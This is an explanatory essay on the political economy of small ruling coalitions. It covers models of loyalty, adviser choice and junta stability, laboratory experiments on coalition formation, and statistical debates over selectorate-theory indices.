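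If both have clean records, the choice depends on what they expect from others. A ruler who thinks the next winner will kill him whatever he does gains nothing by showing mercy, so a cycle of executions can always sustain itself. Mercy can also sustain itself, and does so more easily when rulers have a lot to lose from being killed and when an execution does little to deter new challengers.

Some rulers have spared the predecessors they deposed. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of the 54 leaders held the post more than once, and General Santa Anna returned to power at least five times.

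### Advisers who know too much

A ruler who has killed his rivals has more to lose if he falls, and in the 2026 model this affects his choice of adviser. In each struggle, the ruler does not know whether he is vulnerable or safe. He can take burdensome precautions that guarantee his survival, or go without them and fall if he is vulnerable.

The ruler's adviser gets a signal of whether the ruler is in danger, which is correct with probability θ. An adviser who sees danger can report it or tell the ruler that all is well. If he lies, the rival will reward him if the ruler falls, but the ruler will punish him otherwise. The ruler does not know how large a reward the rival would give.

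The adviser lies if the reward is greater than

w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ)] · (w + π)

where w is his wage, π is the punishment and q is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable. The fraction shrinks as θ rises. An adviser who is sure that the ruler is in danger knows that his lie will work, so he will betray the ruler for anything above his wage. A less competent adviser worries that he has misread the situation and will end up in prison.

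The table uses a wage of 1, a punishment of 4 and a one-in-four chance that the ruler is vulnerable. It assumes that the rival's rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4, so small rewards are the most common.

| Adviser's accuracy | Reward needed to buy him | Chance that the ruler falls | How often the ruler takes precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 19% | 6% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 14% | 15% |
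| 70% | 7.4 | 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 16.0 | 13% | 49% |

A perfectly informed adviser is the most dangerous to a ruler, but one who merely guesses is of little use. The ruler is safest with an adviser who is right about 70 percent of the time. With such an adviser he often takes precautions he does not need, so a ruler with little to fear will choose someone more competent. The more a ruler fears losing office, the closer his chosen adviser's accuracy will be to 70 percent.

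Egorov and Sonin use this to explain how rational dictators end up surrounded by people who cannot warn them. They point to Vladimir Putin, who increasingly relied on old personal connections, including as many as seven former bodyguards he appointed to high office. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support the war.

The model does not fully explain the invasion of Ukraine, however. In it, a ruler who cares more about survival never picks an adviser who makes his fall more likely in the coming struggle. Fear therefore makes him waste money on precautions, whereas the invasion was a gamble. Egorov and Sonin argue, plausibly but outside the formal model, that the same advisers also give poor advice when the ruler's survival is not directly at stake.

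They do not vary the size of the coalition either. The basic model suggests that size matters, since a ruler with three supporters keeps more of the budget than one with 500 and so has more to lose. For that reason alone, he should accept less competent advisers. Having several advisers would help him somewhat, because in an extension with two, each is harder to buy when neither can be sure that the other will join the plot. The ruler can then risk appointing more competent people, but he still chooses less competent ones as his fear grows.

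Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, some crises will destroy the regime unless a highly skilled lieutenant deals with them. A ruler who can purge always prefers a competent lieutenant, and he dismisses an incompetent one as soon as he finds out.

The lieutenant becomes dangerous later, because with each crisis he solves he gains followers and learns the ruler's weaknesses. For a certain number of crises he is too weak to be a threat. After one more, neither man can be sure who would win a fight, and after another the lieutenant is strong enough to take over. Purges, coups and civil war are all possible by then, but the two can also leave each other alone if each needs the other's skills for the next crisis.

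The models differ mainly in timing. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an adviser can ruin the ruler with a single lie, while in Shih and colleagues' model, the ruler has time to use a talented lieutenant before the lieutenant becomes dangerous. A ruler facing invasion may have to risk relying on such a lieutenant. Saddam Hussein had filled crucial posts with incompetent loyalists, and Shih and colleagues blame these appointees for the collapse of his government within three weeks of the American-led attack in 2003.

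### Supporters who outlast the ruler

Selectorate theory assumes that supporters are likely to lose their places when the ruler falls. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a small coalition often survive the ruler's fall. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she argues that insiders can hold a ruler to account in some dictatorships, but not under personalist rulers.

When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, nearly all the top Soviet officials kept their posts. They owed their careers to the party, and Khrushchev did not control the secret police. Selectorate theory would predict strong loyalty in this case, because the coalition was small and the selectorate was huge. Argentina's military rulers removed three presidents between 1976 and 1983, but that is weaker evidence against the theory. A junta draws on a small pool of officers, so under the theory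 its members should be less loyal.

The objection replaces W/S with a much higher chance that a defector keeps his place, which weakens the loyalty norm. In the earlier example, a defector from a coalition of three has a 0.3 percent chance, and the ruler spends 1.06 percent of the budget. If the defector's chance were 50 percent, the ruler would still need only 3.5 percent. At 90 percent he would need 28 percent, and if defectors were certain to keep their places he would need the whole budget. The loyalty norm can therefore hold even when insiders have considerable job security, but it breaks down when they are almost sure of keeping their posts.

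Under personalist rule, supporters are far from sure of keeping their places. Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo, and he put relatives in positions of power. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, so they had little chance of keeping their positions without him. A ruler with three supporters can expect much more loyalty if he made their careers and controls the police who watch them than if they rose through a party or an army that will outlast him.

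## Whether a small ruling group eliminates members until one is left

Each member of a junta may command troops, and any of them might remove another, whereas a minister whom the ruler raised from obscurity has little power of his own. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in his book *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas typically shrink to one man. In his account, one member sooner or later gathers more power than his colleagues and tries to take over. If he succeeds, he rules alone. If he fails, the others get rid of him, and eventually another member of the smaller group tries.

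In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin reply that Tullock overlooked what the survivors would expect to happen next. Two members of a three-man junta may be strong enough to expel the third. But the weaker of the two can see that the stronger could then expel him, so he refuses to take part.

### How the model works

Each member has a fixed amount of power, which could stand for the troops he commands. In every round, members take turns proposing a new ruling group, and the current members vote. Votes count in proportion to power, and a proposal passes if its supporters hold more than half of the current group's total power. Anyone the new group leaves out loses his vote. If no proposal passes, the group stays as it is.

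The members also divide a fixed income in proportion to their power, so each gets more when his colleagues have less power between them. He always prefers a smaller group as long as he belongs to it. Each reorganisation costs everyone a little. Members can promise not to expel one another later, but nothing makes them keep their word.

A stable ruling coalition is a group in which no subset strong enough to remove the others would gain by doing so. Acemoglu and colleagues find these groups by starting with the smallest:

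- **One person** is stable, since nobody is left to expel him.
- **Two people** are never stable. The stronger has more than half the power and expels the weaker.
- **Three people** are stable unless one of them outweighs the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but they would then be an unstable pair.

Larger groups follow the same rule. If P(Z) is the total power of a group Z, and expelled members can never return, then a group X is stable when it contains no smaller stable group Z with

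P(Z) > ½ · P(X)

If the ruling group contains several smaller groups that could take over, the one with the least total power does, because its members get the largest shares. When members are patient enough, the takeover happens in a single step at the start, and the group never changes again.

### Who stays and who goes

Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5 and receive 25, 33 and 42 percent of the income. If A and B expelled C, A's share would rise to 43 percent, but B would expel A in the next round, so A votes against expelling C. A and B each turn down an alliance with C for the same reason, so all three stay.

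If D joins the group with a power of 7.5, A, B and C hold 12 of the 19.5 units of power. They know that the three of them can share power safely, so they expel D. He might offer A and C a different trio, without B. A and C together would have more power than D, so he could not expel them both. But A would get only 19 percent of the income in that group instead of 25, and C would get 32 percent instead of 42. They therefore prefer to expel D, the strongest member, because he would take the largest share.

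Building up his forces would not necessarily save D. Even with a power of 11.5, he would be weaker than the other three combined. He would do better to cut his power to 4.5. A, B and D would then be the stable trio with the least total power, 11.5, and they would expel C instead. D would receive 39 percent of the income. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that disarming does not always help, and in this example D could also save himself by raising his power to 12.5, since he would then outweigh the other three combined and could rule alone.

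Tullock's prediction holds when members care almost entirely about the present. A then joins B against C, accepting 43 percent for one round and ignoring what will follow. C cannot prevent this by approaching A first, because A's share would be larger with B. Once C is gone, B expels A and is the only member left, although B was never the strongest of the three.

### Why three may be safer than two

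Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, conclude from this reasoning that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. This assumes that the stronger member of a pair can expel the weaker. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, also consider an oligarchy where each member has one vote and expulsion takes a majority. Neither member of a pair can then expel the other, so the safe sizes change.

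| Members at the start | Members left if power is slightly unequal | Members left if each has one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |

If each member has one vote, two members of a group of three can safely expel the third, because neither can then outvote the other. A group of four is stable because expelling anyone takes three votes, and any three members know that one of them would be expelled next. In general, a group is stable when every smaller group that could take over from it would be unstable.

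The slightly unequal case seems closer to a junta, where a general with more tanks is unlikely to accept a tied vote as final. A committee whose members all respect its rules might behave more like the case in the last column. In both cases, a group of eight can keep most or all of its members indefinitely, even though every member would like a larger share.

The death of a member can make a stable group unstable. Egorov and Sonin model Stalin and four colleagues as a group whose members have powers of 20, 10, 5, 4 and 3. The group is stable until Stalin dies, and then the three weakest members expel Beria, who has 10. However, Egorov and Sonin chose the numbers to fit the story, and the surviving trio did not last. Khrushchev had pushed the other two aside by 1958.

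### Why selectorate theory gives a different answer

Selectorate theory assumes that a country's institutions fix the number of supporters a ruler needs and that those supporters are equals. In the junta model, members differ in power, and the model is meant to predict the size of the group.

The two can be compared by treating C as the ruler of the first junta. He has 5 of the 12 units of power and needs the support of either A or B, so W is one. In the basic selectorate model, he would keep one of them and drop the other. The one he kept would be safe because he would always need one supporter.

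In the junta model, C needs a supporter only while he needs protection from someone. Once he and A have expelled B, C outweighs A and needs nobody, so W falls from one to zero. A therefore has to consider both whether he will survive the purge and whether C will still need him afterward.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, members of a tiny coalition gain from a purge if they survive it. In the junta model, members A and B would also like to share the income with fewer people, but A refuses to purge anyone because he does not trust what B would do in the next round. The junta model therefore explains why members who want a smaller group may not dare to shrink it.

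Which account applies depends partly on what happens to a purged member's position. If B's deputy inherits his troops and independence, A is as safe as before, and C could repeat such purges many times. The junta model excludes this possibility because nobody from outside the original group can join. A long series of purges is therefore evidence that a ruling group is shrinking only if the purged members' posts disappear too.

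The balance also cannot depend on the ruler's favour. If A and B owe their commands to C, and their troops would obey C over them, their real power is close to zero. C then has more power than A and B combined, so the model predicts one-man rule, however many people are nominally in the ruling group.

### How much patience it takes

Acemoglu and colleagues prove their result for members who are patient enough, and the first example shows roughly how patient that is. Suppose A expects the junta to stay together if he turns down B's offer. Refusing gives him a quarter of the income in every round. Accepting gives him three-sevenths for one round and nothing afterwards. If δ is his discount factor, and the small cost of reorganising is ignored, he accepts when

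(1 − δ) · 3/7 > 1/4

which means that δ must be below 5/12, or about 0.42. Few people care so little about next year.

But a round here lasts as long as B needs to prepare a second purge, which could be much more than a year. If A values each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, he will join B if he expects more than about eight years of safety afterwards. If he also has a one-in-ten chance of dying each year, a little over four years is enough. Old or sick members are therefore the most likely to help with a purge, and a plotter can recruit them more easily if he convinces them that he will be slow to strike again.

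In selectorate theory, patience makes supporters cheaper to keep. Here it makes them unwilling to help remove a colleague.

### When nobody knows who would win

The junta model also assumes that everyone knows how much power everyone else has, and that the side with more power always wins. A turns B down because A is certain to lose to B later. A might decide differently if he had some chance of beating B.

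Suppose A and B can be sure of expelling C, but each would win a later fight between them with a probability proportional to his power. A would then have a 3/7 chance of getting the whole income, which is better than a certain quarter if he cares only about the average result. B would have a 4/7 chance and currently gets a third, so he gains too. They expel C, so the junta that was stable when the outcome of a fight was certain is no longer stable.

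The gain disappears if expelling C is just as risky. A and B together have a 7 in 12 chance of beating C, and A then has a 3 in 7 chance of beating B, so A's overall chance is 3 in 12, which equals the share he already has. A small junta should therefore be in most danger when its members can reliably remove one colleague but cannot tell who would win afterwards. The model, and so this calculation, assumes that death is no worse than losing one's income, and a member who feared for his life would want better odds.

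Surprise is one way to remove a colleague reliably. The model doesn't allow for it, because members make their proposals openly and everyone votes before anyone loses his place, but real plotters can arrest a colleague overnight. If C could seize A without anyone's consent, he would then be more powerful than B and could rule alone. A and B would therefore have good reason to strike first, even though their own alliance would be unsafe.

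In the model, patient members never reduce the group to one, because each can count on the others to see through any offer to betray him and refuse it. This protects a member much less against someone who can remove him without the others' help.

### When members can gain power

The assumption of fixed power matters most for the dispute with Tullock, because his process begins when one member gathers power. Acemoglu and colleagues let D change his power once, before the bargaining starts, but no member can increase his own power after that.

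Suppose C's power is growing and will soon pass 7, the combined power of A and B. If they wait, he will expel them both. If they expel him while they still can, B will then expel A. Either way, one man is left, much as Tullock predicted. A is expelled in both cases, so he has little reason to help stop C. The fear of being next keeps the junta together while power is fixed, but it can also help a member whose power is growing to take over.

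A and B would need a way to cut C's power without expelling him, such as moving some of his regiments to a command that none of the three controls. That might be possible in an army with an established chain of command. It would be harder if C's strength came from a private militia or automated forces that only he could command.

A purge can upset the balance of power among the survivors. Egorov and Sonin assume that the survivors divide an expelled member's power in proportion to their own, which leaves their relative strength unchanged. In the four-man junta, however, C might take over all of D's forces, raising his power to 12.5, against 7 for A and B. A and B should therefore not help expel D unless they have settled who will inherit his troops.

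*Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* examines coalitions in which a member's power changes with his share of the resources. In some cases, a winning coalition may then fail to hold together unless there are limits on how power is distributed or which coalitions can form. This seems likely to matter in a dictatorship, where a larger income can pay for more soldiers.

*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler and an opposition who divide a steady flow of spoils. Power here is the ruler's chance of winning a fight. From time to time, the ruler can grab more power, up to some limit, and the opposition can fight. The two sides can sometimes share power, but their agreements are fragile and always carry some risk of conflict. This arrangement is less stable than a junta that settles down after one round and never changes.

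### When the losers keep their votes

Acemoglu and colleagues compare their junta with a legislature, where members outside the government can still vote. In the legislature, A and B can form a government without C, and A has no reason to fear being excluded next. If B tried to govern alone, A and C, who together have twice B's power, would vote against him. A would want to keep his place, and C would gain nothing from the change and dislikes upheaval.

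The three-man junta includes everyone, while the democratic government needs only the two weakest members. More generally, a junta's ruling group has at least as much combined power as the government the same people would form under democratic rules. Members of a legislature can safely leave someone out of the government because he stays in the legislature and can still protect them.

The comparison does not show that dictatorships are more inclusive, because it starts with the same set of people in both cases, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that many dictatorships start with a much narrower set. It suggests, however, that protecting the losers of a power struggle could make members more willing to exclude a colleague from government, because doing so would no longer expose those who remain to further purges.

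### Voting rules that vote to keep themselves

A ruling group can also concentrate power without expelling anyone, by changing its voting rule. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies which rules are self-maintaining, meaning that no alternative can win a vote to replace them. The group holds this vote under its existing rule, and each voter prefers the rule that makes decisions more likely to match his wishes.

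The strictest version requires a rule to survive whatever voters expect future decisions to look like, provided they all expect the same thing. Indifferent voters keep the existing rule. Among rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes always prevail, only these are self-maintaining:

- a dictatorship;
- a majority vote among three people, whatever the size of the whole group;
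- a rule that gives one person a veto but requires him to win over at least one partner from a fixed list.

The second rule resembles the three-man junta, but the junta survives only because its members look ahead, and the voters under this rule do not look ahead at all. Changing the rule takes two of the three voters, and no two would both prefer a change. Any two already get their way when they agree, so a new rule could not help them in those cases. When they disagree, a new rule can help one only by hurting the other.

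The result for three people also depends on the assumptions about voters. Gafni shows that only dictatorship survives among the same class of rules if voters are equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of one another, and may vote for a change when they are indifferent. For instance, two of the three rulers might accept a rule that gives outsiders more influence, because its gains and losses cancel out for them.

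Gafni's three rulers also have no spoils to divide. In an extension, members of the ruling group share an income equally. If they care only about that income, two members of a trio vote to exclude the third, and only groups of one or two are stable. This matches the earlier table for members with one vote each, except that the members in Gafni's extension are short-sighted and also break up groups of four and eight. The two lines of research therefore give little independent support to the idea that a greedy junta naturally settles at three members.

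Their results on foresight are more alike. When Gafni lets voters consider where a change might lead, they keep some rules for groups of four and five that short-sighted voters would replace. They do so for much the same reason that A refuses to expel C. The first change would benefit them, but it could lead to a second that leaves them worse off than they were at the start.

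## Laboratory experiments with small coalitions

The selectorate model assumes that a ruler's supporters weigh a large bribe today against an uncertain place in the coalition tomorrow, and the junta model assumes that members look two purges ahead. Economists and political scientists have tested whether people reason this way by paying volunteers to play similar games. The experimenter can set W at exactly one and see every payment the leader makes. Nobody can do that with a real government, and national data rarely distinguish a ruler with three supporters from one with thirty.

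### Leaders who need one supporter

Bausch (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, compared leaders of small groups that could go to war with each other. According to the project's grant record on Grantome, a leader in an "autocratic" group needed the support of only one other player to win a bonus, so W was one. A leader in a "democratic" group needed a majority of votes.

As the theory predicts, autocratic leaders spent less on public goods and kept more for themselves, and their citizens ended up worse off. In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015), another of Bausch's experiments, leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Those who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one were more likely to give private goods to particular people.

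A majority of a small group is only a few people, so both kinds of leader would count as having a tiny coalition in national politics. The difference could still matter because the coalition size at which supporters start to prefer public goods depends on the price of those goods. The experiments support the direction of the prediction, but they do not measure how spending changes as W falls from ten to three to one, the range where the basic model predicts it will level off.

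Bausch also expected democratic groups to fight better if their members could talk to each other. Members who will share in the public goods have a reason to tell the leader what they are good at, while those outside a small coalition have none. Democratic groups seemed to organise somewhat more efficiently, but they won no more often.

A later experiment, *Democracy and War Effort* (Bausch 2017), comes closer to testing loyalty. Groups punished democratic leaders for losing wars more often than autocratic ones. This fits the idea that a small coalition protects a ruler against bad luck, but the same result could occur if followers were equally forgiving of both kinds of leader, because autocrats need fewer of them. Suppose a leader has four followers, and each independently forgives a defeat half the time. A leader who needs one of them survives 94 percent of defeats, and a leader who needs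 two survives 69 percent.

### Whether leaders keep the same supporters

Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2016), in *Persistence of Power*, studied budget committees rather than dictatorships, but the committee leaders also needed just one supporter. The experiment put 156 New York University students into committees of three. In each round, the leader proposed how to divide 200 tokens, worth $20, and the proposal passed if one other member voted for it. If it failed, the group drew a new leader at random and had fewer tokens to divide. After a proposal passed, there was a 70 percent chance of another round with the same three people.

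The experiment compared three ways of choosing the next leader. Agranov and colleagues predicted what players would do if they ignored earlier rounds, much as the basic selectorate model assumes. Under this assumption, the leader would pay one partner, picked at random each time, and give the third member nothing. The table compares this prediction with what experienced players did when the first proposal of a round passed.

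| Who led the next round | Predicted payment to the one partner | Proposals that paid one partner | Proposals that paid both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drawn at random | 53 tokens | 28% | 72% |
| The same leader, if the proposal passed | 96 tokens | 48% | 52% |
| The same leader, if a majority agreed in a separate vote | 53 tokens | 58% | 42% |

The prediction failed badly in the separate vote, which is the closest of the three to selectorate theory. The other two members were expected to remove the leader after every round, since each would hope to lead next. Instead, leaders tended to stay in power and keep the same partners on the same terms. They also paid their partners more than predicted. A leader with one partner kept about 107 tokens on average, which left the partner with about 93 instead of 53.

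Supporters were therefore more loyal than predicted, and also cost more. The players seem to have relied on favours and punishments, rewarding people who had treated them well and excluding those who had not. Agranov and colleagues show that such behaviour can be rational even if players remember only who last broke the pattern. Fear of exclusion is unlikely to be the reason. In a group of three, a member who helped remove the leader had a one-in-three chance of leading next and the same chance of being the new leader's only partner, so the loyalty norm should have been weak.

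Students who had just met came to rely on each other within a few rounds, which is another reason to doubt the claim that a challenger cannot build a reputation. However, the students could send private messages before each proposal, so some of the trust may have come from explicit promises.

Partnerships were much weaker in an experiment with no leader. Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, had 72 people in Vienna play in groups of three, with 12 points to divide every second. Any player could propose a division at any moment. Players received points as long as two of them had chosen the same division. Each group played until it had spent 30 seconds in agreement. The players met new opponents in each of 20 games, and the table covers the last ten.

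| Division | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, among all three | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| Equal, between two | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal, between two | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal, among all three | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

About two-thirds of the time, two players were shutting out the third, but the same pair rarely stayed together for long. The outsider could offer one of the insiders a better deal and start paying it within a second. When the two insiders had unequal shares, the outsider most often teamed up with the one getting less. The equal three-way split lasted about three times as long as any other arrangement. It appealed particularly to people who described themselves as unwilling to take risks, which suggests that they valued its stability as well as its fairness.

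Tremewan and Vanberg found some loyalty in the early games. Each better offer that a player's partner had passed up made the player about 6 percentage points less likely to accept an outside offer. This effect almost disappeared in the later games.

The Vienna and New York results probably differ because outsiders could do more in Vienna. There, a challenger could pay a defector at once, and the defector could return to the old partner a moment later. In New York, only the leader could make proposals, and an outsider had to wait for the leader to fall. A ruler's few supporters may therefore be loyal partly because rivals cannot bid for them, which would give the ruler good reason to keep his generals from meeting privately.

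Every group in these two experiments had three members, so neither could show whether leaders can keep supporters loyal with smaller rewards as the selectorate grows. The game in ABLConnect's *Participant Instructions*, which a Harvard teaching site published without results, is better suited to testing this. A leader has 100 points to keep, to share equally among "eligible" members, or to spend on a public good that costs 40 and gives everyone 5. Only eligible members vote on the leader. If they remove him, everyone gets 1 point for that round, and a random draw reassigns the roles of leader, eligible member and ineligible member among all the players.

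As in the $1,000 example, supporters prefer cash if there are few of them, here fewer than eight. The amount a leader must pay to keep them loyal depends on the size of the group. Suppose that there are three eligible members, that leaders never buy the public good and that the match is long. In a group of ten, including the leader, a member who votes the leader out can expect an average of 10 points a round from then on, because every position is equally likely. The leader must therefore pay each of the three about 10 points, or 30 in all. In a group of 50, about 6 points in all would be enough.

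Defection is attractive in this game partly because it offers a chance of becoming leader, which supporters in the basic selectorate model do not have. Including that chance may be realistic when the supporters are generals.

### Whether groups of three stay together

At the University of Hawaii, 132 students played a version of the junta model. Each group had three members, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, who had $5 to divide in proportion to power. A randomly chosen member proposed who should stay, and the proposal passed if its supporters held more than half of the group's power. Anyone left out got nothing. If two members remained, the stronger could then expel the weaker and take the whole $5, or the two could agree to stop there.

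No member outweighed the other two combined, so Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model predicts that all three would always stay together. All three stayed together in about 30 percent of the early games and 40 percent of the later ones. In the first few games, more than half the groups ended with a single member holding everything, which is closer to Tullock's prediction than to the model's.

Most of these games depended on whether the weakest member accepted an alliance. The middle member proposed one 73 percent of the time, and the weakest accepted 39 percent of those offers. In 70 percent of the resulting pairs, the middle member then expelled the weakest. The remaining pairs split the money, although the model predicts that no such pair can last.

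With experience, the weakest members proposed keeping all three members more often, in 76 percent of their later proposals compared with 41 percent of their early ones, and became less willing to join a stronger partner. But the middle members kept proposing the alliance just as often, because doing so still earned them more, $2.84 on average compared with $1.80 for proposing that everyone stay.

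The experimenters classified 23 percent of the players as short-sighted and 44 percent as playing much as the model predicts. The other 33 percent took advantage of people who might not look ahead. A junta can therefore shrink even if most of its members understand the danger, because a strong member who thinks a weaker one might accept a dangerous alliance has reason to propose it.

### Small stakes and short exclusions

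Participants in these experiments risked far less than people in real politics, who can lose their careers or be killed. A student in Hawaii who lost a game was playing another one minutes later. Students in New York earned about $20 for two hours, and players in Vienna earned about €15 for one hour.

Higher stakes may help a group stay together. In some sessions in Hawaii, the experimenters raised the pot for the last game to $50, and 62 percent of groups kept all three members, compared with 40 percent in last games with $5 or $20 at stake. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 11 sessions, although a regression on the individual games finds an effect. If the effect is real, generals who could lose everything should be more careful to keep their coalition together than students playing for $5.

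The Hawaiian students, however, needed several games to learn how risky it was to join a stronger partner, and many learned by being expelled. A member of a real junta can usually make that mistake only once, so the early games, in which most groups collapsed, may be the better guide to real juntas.

Plotting was also unusually attractive because failed plots went unpunished. When the weakest member turned down an alliance, the middle member still earned about $1.82 on average, slightly more than the $1.80 from proposing that everyone stay. If a failed plot had left the plotter with nothing, and the weakest members had accepted just as often, the average return from plotting would have fallen from $2.84 to about $1.74, slightly less than from proposing that everyone stay.

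The threat of execution might therefore have kept more of these groups together, but it might also have tempted members to strike first, which the rules of the game did not allow.

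## Data on spending, corruption and growth under small coalitions

Researchers rarely know how many supporters a ruler needs, so they infer this number, W, from political institutions. Most of the statistical evidence for selectorate theory comes from two indices built this way.

### What the indices measure

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built the first index for their 2003 book. They combined parts of the Polity score, a widely used rating of how democratic a government is, with a yes-or-no variable from Arthur Banks's data, according to Clarke and Stone. The index of W has only five values and the index of S has three. W and W/S are almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so researchers cannot use the indexes to tell whether a ruler behaves as he does because he needs few supporters or because he can easily replace them.

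Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced it with an index built from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts about the politics of nearly every country since 1789. It has four components:

- how independent the body overseeing elections is;
- how independent opposition parties are of the government;
- how easily people can form a party;
- how open the succession is, which is low if rulers inherit power or come from the military or a single party.

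To put the components on a common scale, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith subtract each one's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. They then average the four results and stretch the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1. If xⱼ is a country's rating on component j in a given year, then

w = ¼ · Σ (xⱼ − average of xⱼ) / (standard deviation of xⱼ)

index = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w)

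This index takes thousands of values, but none of them counts people, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that the ruler needs the support of 40 percent of any group. A junta of three officers that banned all parties and cancelled elections would get much the same score as a military government that did the same but depended on 300 officers. A dictator could also go from five essential supporters to three without changing any of the index's four components. If he then let a few harmless parties register to please foreign donors, his score would rise although he still depended on the same three people.

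Knutsen and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach, drawing on about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size of the groups that supported some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. Their estimates are closer to a headcount, but they still don't measure W, because a regime's supporters include many people it could lose and still stay in power.

A V-Dem policy brief reports that regimes with larger and more socially diverse support last significantly longer. This can still be consistent with the idea that small coalitions keep rulers safe, because a regime can outlast its ruler, as the Soviet regime did when Khrushchev fell, and a ruler with millions of supporters may need only a few of them to stay in office.

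### Whether W matters apart from democracy

In their 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimate that people under the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than people under the smallest, and that illiteracy is 20 to 40 percent lower. They also compare two hypothetical countries that both start with an income of $2,000 per person. After a century, income would still be $2,000 in the country with a small coalition but $23,627 in the one with a large coalition.

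Countries with large coalitions on this index are mostly democracies, and the index correlates at 0.8 with ratings of democracy. This makes it hard to show that W matters apart from everything else democracies have in common. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tried to do so by controlling for democracy, but Clarke and Stone show that this method did not work.

When two causes overlap, an ordinary regression estimates the effect of each from the part it does not share with the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead removed from the democracy rating everything that W and S could predict, and used what was left as the control. This attributed to W everything it shared with democracy, exactly as if they had left democracy out. They did the same with national income, so they attributed the effects of wealth to W too.

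Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the actual control variables. The table gives the estimated difference between the largest and smallest coalitions.

| Outcome | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending, as a share of GDP | 2.3 points higher | 4.5 points lower |
| Savings rate | 12.6 points higher | No clear difference |
| Annual economic growth | 1.7 points higher | No clear difference |
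| Life expectancy | 13.5 years longer | Less than 3.4 years longer |

The estimated effect of coalition size (W) on savings depended heavily on the method. Rich countries save more and tend to have large coalitions, so attributing the effect of income to W raised the estimate by 23 points. Attributing the effect of democracy to W lowered it by about 8 points.

Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone checked, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 significantly contradicted the theory. All three indicators of private goods (corruption, black markets and construction) lost significance. The effects on illiteracy and infant mortality remained but were much smaller.

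These corrections may go too far in places. The growth estimate, for example, controls for civil liberties, investment and savings. If large coalitions raise growth by protecting liberties and encouraging investment, holding these constant hides much of the effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues told Clarke and Stone that they used their method because democracy depends on W. That is a reason to leave democracy out and estimate the total effect of W, but it does not justify claiming that W has an effect separate from democracy.

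In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests that did not use it. They controlled for the elements of democracy they did not consider part of W. The index of W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements did for 25 of them. This is better evidence for the theory than the original tests were, but it depends on which elements of democracy are counted as part of W.

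Clarke and Stone had also tried a different measure of W/S, from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. Ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were unclear and only two supported it. But Powell's book is about elections in democracies, so this check provides little evidence about dictators.

Both sides accept that democracies generally provide more public goods than dictatorships. But if the cause is competitive elections and a free press rather than coalition size, there is no particular reason to expect a dictator with three essential supporters to govern worse than one with thirty, since neither dictator allows such elections or a free press.

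### Differences among autocracies

The best evidence on small coalitions would therefore come from comparing autocracies with each other. The indices are weakest here because an index with five values has to put very different dictatorships in the same group. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* criticises both the theory's concepts and its measures when used for this purpose.

Some autocracies also did far better than the theory suggests. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) tests the theory on East Asia's "developmental states", whose governments steered investment to industrialise quickly. South Korea, for example, grew fast under Park Chung-hee, a ruler whom few people could remove.

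Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared the newer index with eight common measures of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. The index generally predicted policy better, even among nondemocracies alone. But this may only mean that dictators who tolerate opposition parties govern differently from those who ban them, so it does not show that the number of essential supporters affects policy.

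Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compare autocracies by how concentrated power is. They contrast personalist rule, meaning rule by one person or a small elite, with "institutionalised" autocracy, where a party, an army hierarchy or a legislature limits the ruler. Their examples of the latter include Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party. Between 1961 and 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4 percent in personalist ones.

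These averages could reflect other differences between the countries, so Blattman and colleagues also examine how income per person changes when a country switches type. They allow for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes each year and the country's income in the four previous years. They include past income because governments often fall during recessions. The table shows how much lower or higher income is in the first year under personalist rule than under institutionalised autocracy, for six ways of identifying personalist rule.

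| Basis for calling a regime personalist | Difference in income per person | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler holds many offices and is free of party and military limits | −1.0% | Yes |
| Few branches of government can veto policy | −0.9% | Yes |
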